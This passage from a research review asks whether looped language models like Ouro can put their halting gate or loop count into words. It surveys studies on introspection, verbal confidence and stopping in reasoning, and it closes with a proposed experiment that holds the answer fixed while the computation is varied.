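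Zhu and colleagues also tested how much later tokens rely on the four loops' separate caches. With all four caches, the smaller Ouro model scored 78.9% on GSM8K and 82.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. When they kept only the last loop's cache while the model wrote its answer, the scores were 78.9% and 80.4%. Keeping only the first loop's cache lowered them to 18.7% and 8.4%. Later tokens hardly need a record of the earlier loops to solve these problems, so ordinary use gives a model little opportunity to learn to use one. Software that discards the earlier loops' caches to save memory would also discard most of the gate's earlier inputs.

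*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes another looped design that keeps even less information. A single carried state is the only connection between one loop and the next, and the cache does not grow with the number of loops. The loop count would be available to later tokens only if the carried state happened to record it.

Information can also arrive too late in the network to influence what the model writes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tested how accurately Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, could describe preferences trained into it. The model's descriptions were markedly more faithful when training changed only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when it changed later layers too. The paper speculates that a model can report a preference only if the information appears early enough for the layers that produce words to use it.

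An exit gate reads the last layer, which seems the worst place on this account, although a looped model feeds that layer's output into the next loop. Kirin trained probes on the hidden states of the larger Ouro models to rank finished answers by quality. At layer 8 of 48, the probe picked the best answer 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% by chance. By the third loop it was as accurate as probes on the last layers. Looping therefore seems to bring late information to early layers, but this helps only if the model runs another loop.

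### The nearest tests on looped models

No published experiment appears to have asked a looped language model to report its stopping step or the output of its gate. The closest experiment tests whether Ouro can detect a change to its hidden state. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) added directions representing 50 concepts to the hidden states of four Ouro models, then asked each model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. They ran 64 trials per concept, varied the number of loops from one to eight, and injected the concept at each loop in turn. Another language model judged the replies, and the researchers subtracted false alarms that occurred without an injection when calculating the detection score.

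The models detected the concept mainly when Chen and colleagues injected it near the end, and they became better at naming it only when the injection came in the final loop. Extra loops after an injection did not make it easier to report. If the same holds for naturally occurring information, a model would rarely report a gate reading from an early loop. However, later loops may have overwritten the injected concept, leaving nothing to detect. A probe on the final loop could have tested this. Singh and colleagues' objection also applies, because a model that reports an injection may have detected only that something was unusual.

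Chen and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether mathematical solutions were right and whether answers were safe, and compared these judgments with linear probes on the hidden states. As the number of loops grew, the written judgments improved and the probes slowly got worse, so the gap between them narrowed partly because the hidden states became less readable. The solutions came from a different model, Qwen3-235B, so this tests how well a model can check an answer more than how well it can assess its own.

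Tests on ordinary language models give little reason to expect spontaneous reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes interventions on eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, followed by questions about what had changed. The results were null, but most of the models were tested at only one site in the network and one strength of intervention. According to the paper, this does not rule out access elsewhere, and reports of artificial changes may reveal little about reports of normal processing.

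In Kirin's work, a probe predicted whether a reasoning version of Ouro would answer logic questions correctly, without any report from the model. The probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's working, and only runs that had not yet stated an answer were included. Its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for token probabilities. Question difficulty cannot fully explain this result, because when the model had answered the same question once correctly and once incorrectly, the probe scored the correct run higher 74% of the time. That figure comes from 73 pairs, and the same comparison on GSM8K was inconclusive.

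A language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. Much of the information was in the visible text, so a correct forecast from Ouro about its own answer would not show that it had read its hidden states. Kirin found no evidence that Ouro uses the information the probe reads.

### How models produce a stated confidence

Confidence is the only internal estimate for which researchers have traced in detail how a model puts it into words. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The model might work out a rating only when it reaches the request, or it might assess the answer while producing it and retrieve that assessment later. The model can't use later text when it processes a token, so anything it computes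 right after the answer, before the request, is independent of the request.

Kumaran and colleagues found a stored assessment at the line break that follows the answer. When they added a direction for high or low confidence to the hidden state there, the rating the model gave many tokens later rose or fell. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25. The same change worked best in layers 30 to 35 at the position where the model writes its rating, and had no effect at the token just after the line break.

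The researchers also swapped states between trials. When a confident trial received the line-break state from an unconfident one, its confidence rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swapping states between two confident trials had a much smaller effect. The line-break state therefore carries confidence as well as the content of the answer.

To find the route, they blocked some positions from attending to others and counted how often the rating changed. The prompt was short and asked for a number from 0 to 9.

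| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rating position to the token after the line break (control) | about 10% | – |
| Rating position to the question and answer | about 10% | – |
| Rating position to the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break to the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The model apparently assesses the answer at the line break and reads the result from there when it writes the rating. This can't be the only path, since about four-fifths of ratings survived the blocking.

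The stored assessment contains more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra content, the stated ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly less accurately than token probability did, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

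Kumaran and colleagues repeated their interventions on Gemma at the position just before the answer, whose final state produces the answer's first token. Steering, restoring or averaging out the state there had no effect on stated confidence. In a looped model that answers with one letter, this is the position where the gate determines whether to stop. If Ouro works as Gemma does, its stated confidence would come from a new assessment made after the answer, which could agree with the gate without drawing on it. Gemma has no loops or gate, so this analogy still needs to be tested.

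The signal that controls a model's behaviour can also differ from the one behind its stated confidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models that accept images to make simple choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. They measured the difference between the output layer's scores for the two answers. A larger difference predicted a right answer even among images of equal objective difficulty. When the models could decline to answer, they mostly declined where the difference was small, which raised the accuracy of their remaining answers to nearly 100%. These models acted on their answer scores, while Gemma's token probabilities explained only a tenth of the variation in its stated confidence. The comparison is loose because the tasks and most of the models were different.

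### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If a looped model doesn't report its gate on its own, one could train it to. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when they are trained to report their accuracy. They asked ten open-weight models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. Without training, the estimates had almost no correlation with the true values (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73.

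The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Yax and colleagues took the second from a probe on the trained network rather than from its text output. The training also left the networks unable to answer the questions, so they were estimating the accuracy the original networks had before this training.

They mainly wanted to know which signal the estimates followed. Besides accuracy, they measured output consistency, which has the same formula as the Continuous Thought Machine's certainty and is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option. A model that gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a consistency of 0.88. If the 0.97 option is wrong, the model's accuracy on that question is 0.01.

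The model's estimates of its accuracy correlated more strongly with actual accuracy on questions similar to the training data, and more strongly with consistency on less similar questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on medical questions and tested on different specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model strongly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

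Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency first-person metacognition, because it depends on a property of the model's own current state. They compare tracking accuracy to a third-person view, in which the model has learned how well it does on certain topics, as an outsider could from its record. The model learned to track consistency early in training and could also do so on new subjects. It learned to track accuracy later, and mainly for questions similar to those in training.

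A model trained to report its stopping step could learn either to read its halting gate or to guess from the question. It might learn, for example, that chemistry questions usually take it three loops, which would give good average accuracy without any access to the gate. Reports that stayed accurate on unfamiliar subjects would be better evidence that the model was reading its own state. They wouldn't be conclusive, because long or difficult questions may take more loops in every subject, and the model could be guessing from length or difficulty.

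### Reports of time and length

Models are bad at estimating how long their own work takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gave four models 68 tasks and asked each for an estimate in seconds before it began. The median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for the older GPT-4o, and the correlations between estimated and true durations were 0.55 and 0.35. Two small open models came closer on average, but their estimates did not correlate significantly with the true durations.

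The models' time estimates seemed to rest on how hard a task sounds. Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished first, and GPT-5 identified the longer task in only two of them. Estimates made after finishing a task weren't much better. GPT-4o typically estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8.

Seconds are an unfair unit because the same 200 tokens can take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and the prompt doesn't identify the machine. Tokens are a fairer unit because they are part of the model's own output. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked coding agents to predict how many tokens they would use on a task, and found that the predictions correlated modestly with actual use. The agents systematically guessed too low, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-4o had guessed too high in seconds, so the errors do not come from one general bias about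 effort.

A model's hidden states contain more information about the length of its reasoning than these estimates suggest. According to *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a linear probe on the activations for a question can predict how many tokens of reasoning will follow, before the model has written any. Adding a certain direction to the activations made the reasoning longer or shorter, so the information is at least closely related to what controls the length.

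*Fuel Gauge* (2026) proposes that the prompt alone determines the expected length of a model's output, because models write more on questions that are harder for them, and builds a predictor on this basis. If so, an outsider who could judge that difficulty could also predict the length, and the information would not be private to the model. The model's own forecast would then count as self-knowledge only if it were more accurate than the outsider's.

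In a looped model, the number of tokens may also be a poor measure of how much computation the model did. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical construction in which the model writes down only every $L$th step of a calculation and keeps the steps between in its recurrent state. With $L = 4$, a trace of 100 tokens would represent 400 steps. The paper offers this as a conjecture about real language models and reports no experiments to support it. If the conjecture is correct, a model could report the exact length of its written reasoning and still leave out most of its computation.

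### The decision to end written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and learn during training when to stop. After each token, the output layer assigns a probability to a marker that ends the reasoning. Like $\lambda_t$, this is a conditional probability of stopping, so the same formula turns these probabilities into a distribution over lengths. Ending the reasoning is therefore a form of learned halting, with the output layer as the gate.

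A model can put its halting signal into words much more easily when it writes out its reasoning. The reasoning stays in its context, so when the model generates later tokens it can use information about how long the reasoning was and how often it changed course. Anyone else with the transcript can get the same information.

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) compared this halting decision with stated confidence, using three 32-billion-parameter models on five sets of problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The researchers marked every sentence in each run that proposed an answer the model could have accepted. In 84 to 89% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it did so about five to nine times before it stopped.

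At each proposal, Cheng and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then checked whether it stopped there. The Spearman rank correlation between the rating and stopping was 0.15 over all proposals and 0.22 among proposals in the same run.

Neither figure could have reached 1. Stopping is a yes-or-no event, and if a share $p$ of proposals end the reasoning, even a perfect ranking gives a Spearman correlation of at most

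$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

With one proposal in eight, the highest possible correlation is 0.57. Cheng and colleagues put the maximums for their data at 0.59 and 0.57. The observed correlations are about a quarter and two-fifths of these, so the link is still weak.

The hidden states told them more. They averaged the states in which the models had given high ratings, subtracted the average for low ratings, and so obtained a direction for confidence. On a test set with equal numbers of final and earlier proposals, where the ceiling is 0.87, they compared how well the ratings and the position of the state along this direction matched stopping:

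| Model | Stated confidence | Hidden state along the confidence direction |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.26 | 0.64 |

On runs that ended in a wrong answer, the stated ratings barely correlated with stopping (0.09 and −0.03), while the hidden-state measure still reached 0.36 and 0.58. In the third model, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, the hidden-state measure did not correlate with stopping, so the link between confidence and stopping in the other two models is not universal.

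Cheng and colleagues then pushed the states towards confidence after a proposal, which shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average. Pushing them the other way lengthened it by 2,511, and accuracy changed little. Pushing the states along a direction taken from the difference between final and earlier proposals also controlled stopping, but it hardly changed the stated ratings. Confidence can therefore influence stopping, but so can other things that barely affect the ratings.

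Models also stop without being confident. Some runs ended with remarks such as "Given how much time I have spent, I think I will go with X". This resembles the falling threshold in Ackerman's account of human problem-solving. An observer who took stopping as a sign of confidence would misread such runs.

### Why training on confidence can still shorten reasoning

Given such weak correlations, teaching a model to state its confidence might seem unlikely to affect when it stops. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, found that it does. They paused models at intermediate points in their reasoning, had them produce a trial answer, and computed a confidence score from the probabilities of its $n$ tokens:

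$$c = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

A trial answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The models were then trained to state this score as a percentage. The loss covered only the percentage, so the training did not reward shorter text or earlier stopping. The training also used no correct answers.

Afterwards the models ran normally, without any request for confidence, and wrote 10 to 19% fewer tokens on average across five benchmarks. The largest reduction on a single benchmark was about 25%. Average accuracy changed by about one point or less. To check that the content of the labels mattered, Hosseini and colleagues trained two of the models on other targets:

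| Training target | Change in tokens, Gemma-4-E2B | Change in tokens, Nemotron-Nano-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Same scores, shuffled between examples | −0.1% | +4.0% |
| Position in the reasoning | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the trial answer was right | +5.9% | −2.9% |

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect, because shuffling the scores removed it. More surprisingly, labels based on actual correctness worked less well than the model's own probabilities.

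These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, partly because a model's stated rating and its decision to stop can be weakly correlated even if a common cause strongly influences both. Suppose an internal confidence has a correlation of 0.4 with the rating and 0.4 with the decision, and nothing else connects the two. The rating and the decision would then have a correlation of only about 0.16. The steering results suggest a common cause of this kind, because changing the internal state changed both.

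The two studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Cheng and colleagues used the ratings that models give without special training. Hosseini and colleagues trained models to state confidence that matched their token probabilities, which in Gemma 3 had explained only a tenth of the variation in untrained ratings. To do this, the network had to separate confident states from unconfident ones more clearly, using the same weights that produce its reasoning.

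Finally, training can lower the token count by reducing the number of proposals, without strengthening the correlation between a model's ratings and which proposal ends its reasoning. For example, a model might stop after its eighth proposal and rate every proposal 7 or 8 at random, so its ratings carry no information about when it will stop. If training makes it stop after the sixth, the reasoning is about a quarter shorter, but the ratings can be as uninformative as before.

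Hosseini and colleagues did not measure whether stated confidence predicted stopping better after training, so it is still unclear which of these explanations accounts for most of the effect. Repeating Cheng and colleagues' ratings on the same models before and after the training would show whether stated confidence had become a better predictor of stopping.

### An experiment with the answer held fixed

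Experimenters can also test directly whether a looped model can report its halting signal. The main difficulty is that the model could guess its answer from the text. If it says it needed many loops on a hard question, it may have just judged the question hard, as any reader could. The experimenter therefore has to change the computation while keeping the text the same.

Ouro and a multiple-choice exam would be enough to test whether a model can report when it halts. Each answer is one letter, so there is one stopping step to report, whereas a paragraph has a separate one for every token. The experimenter runs each question with two, three and four loops at the position that produces the letter, and keeps the questions where the letter is the same every time. There should be plenty of these, since the smaller model's MMLU accuracy rises only from 60% to 67% between two loops and four. *Retrofitting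 Recurrent Depth* argues for fixing the number of loops by hand, because this separates the effect of the loops from how well the halting head chooses among them.

The experimenter then asks the model how many loops it used, and runs every token of the question and the reply at four loops. Ouro has presumably never learned to answer such a question, so it needs some training on runs with known loop counts. This training could be limited to a small set of added weights that are active only while the model writes its report. The answer would still come from the original network, which avoids the problem in Yax and colleagues' study.

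A second manipulation keeps the number of loops at three and changes what the gate reads. The experimenter shifts the state after loop 2 along the gate's own weights $w$ before passing it on:

$$h_2' = h_2 + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad \lambda_2' = \sigma\big(w\cdot h_2 + b + \alpha\lVert w\rVert\big)$$

Raising the gate's output from 0.2 to 0.8 takes a shift of $\alpha\lVert w\rVert = 2.77$. This intervention has two controls. The first applies a shift of equal size at right angles to $w$, which changes the state but not the gate's output. The second changes only the copy of the state that the gate reads and passes the original state on. With the number of loops fixed, that change cannot affect later tokens, so any effect on the reports would indicate a fault in the set-up.

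The observer can be a second copy of the same model with the same training in reporting. It reads the transcript from the beginning, always with four loops. It has the same information as the first copy about the questions and Ouro's usual behavior, and lacks only the states saved during the original run. Kumaran and colleagues could feed Gemma's answer back to it in a prompt because an ordinary transformer recomputes the same states. Doing that here would erase the manipulation, which is why the second copy is a good observer.

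The score is the share of pairs in which the model reports more loops for the run that had more, with ties counting as half. Both runs in a pair have the same text, so the observer gives the same reply to both and scores exactly 50%. With 400 pairs, each from a different question, the uncertainty is about five percentage points either way. The experimenter should also ask for reports on ordinary runs, where the gate chooses the stopping step. If the model and the observer do equally well on these, the model's accurate reports in ordinary use are not evidence of access.

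| What changes the model's reports | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing; they match the observer's | The model infers its effort from the text |
| The number of loops, but not the shift along $w$ | A trace of depth reaches the model's words, but the gate's signal does not |
| The shift along $w$, but not the shift at right angles | Information that drives the gate also reaches the model's words |
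| Both shifts equally | The model detects a disturbance, without knowing what kind |

If the model's reports match the number of loops, it may only be detecting gaps in the cache. Repeating the test with only the last completed loop's cache would remove the gaps and show whether the states themselves encode the number of loops.

The result in the third row would need another check. Shifting the state along $w$ might change the model's confidence, and the model might have learned to report fewer loops when its confidence is high. The experimenter should therefore ask the model for a confidence rating in a separate copy of each run. If the reported number of loops still follows the gate's output among runs with equal ratings, the model is reporting something closer to the halting signal itself.

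A null result would be harder to interpret, but a probe trained on the saved states could test whether they reveal how many loops ran. If the probe also fails, the information probably never reached the later tokens. If the probe succeeds while the reports stay at 50%, the saved states contain the information, but the model has not learned to put it into words. More training, or training that starts in earlier layers, might then change the result.
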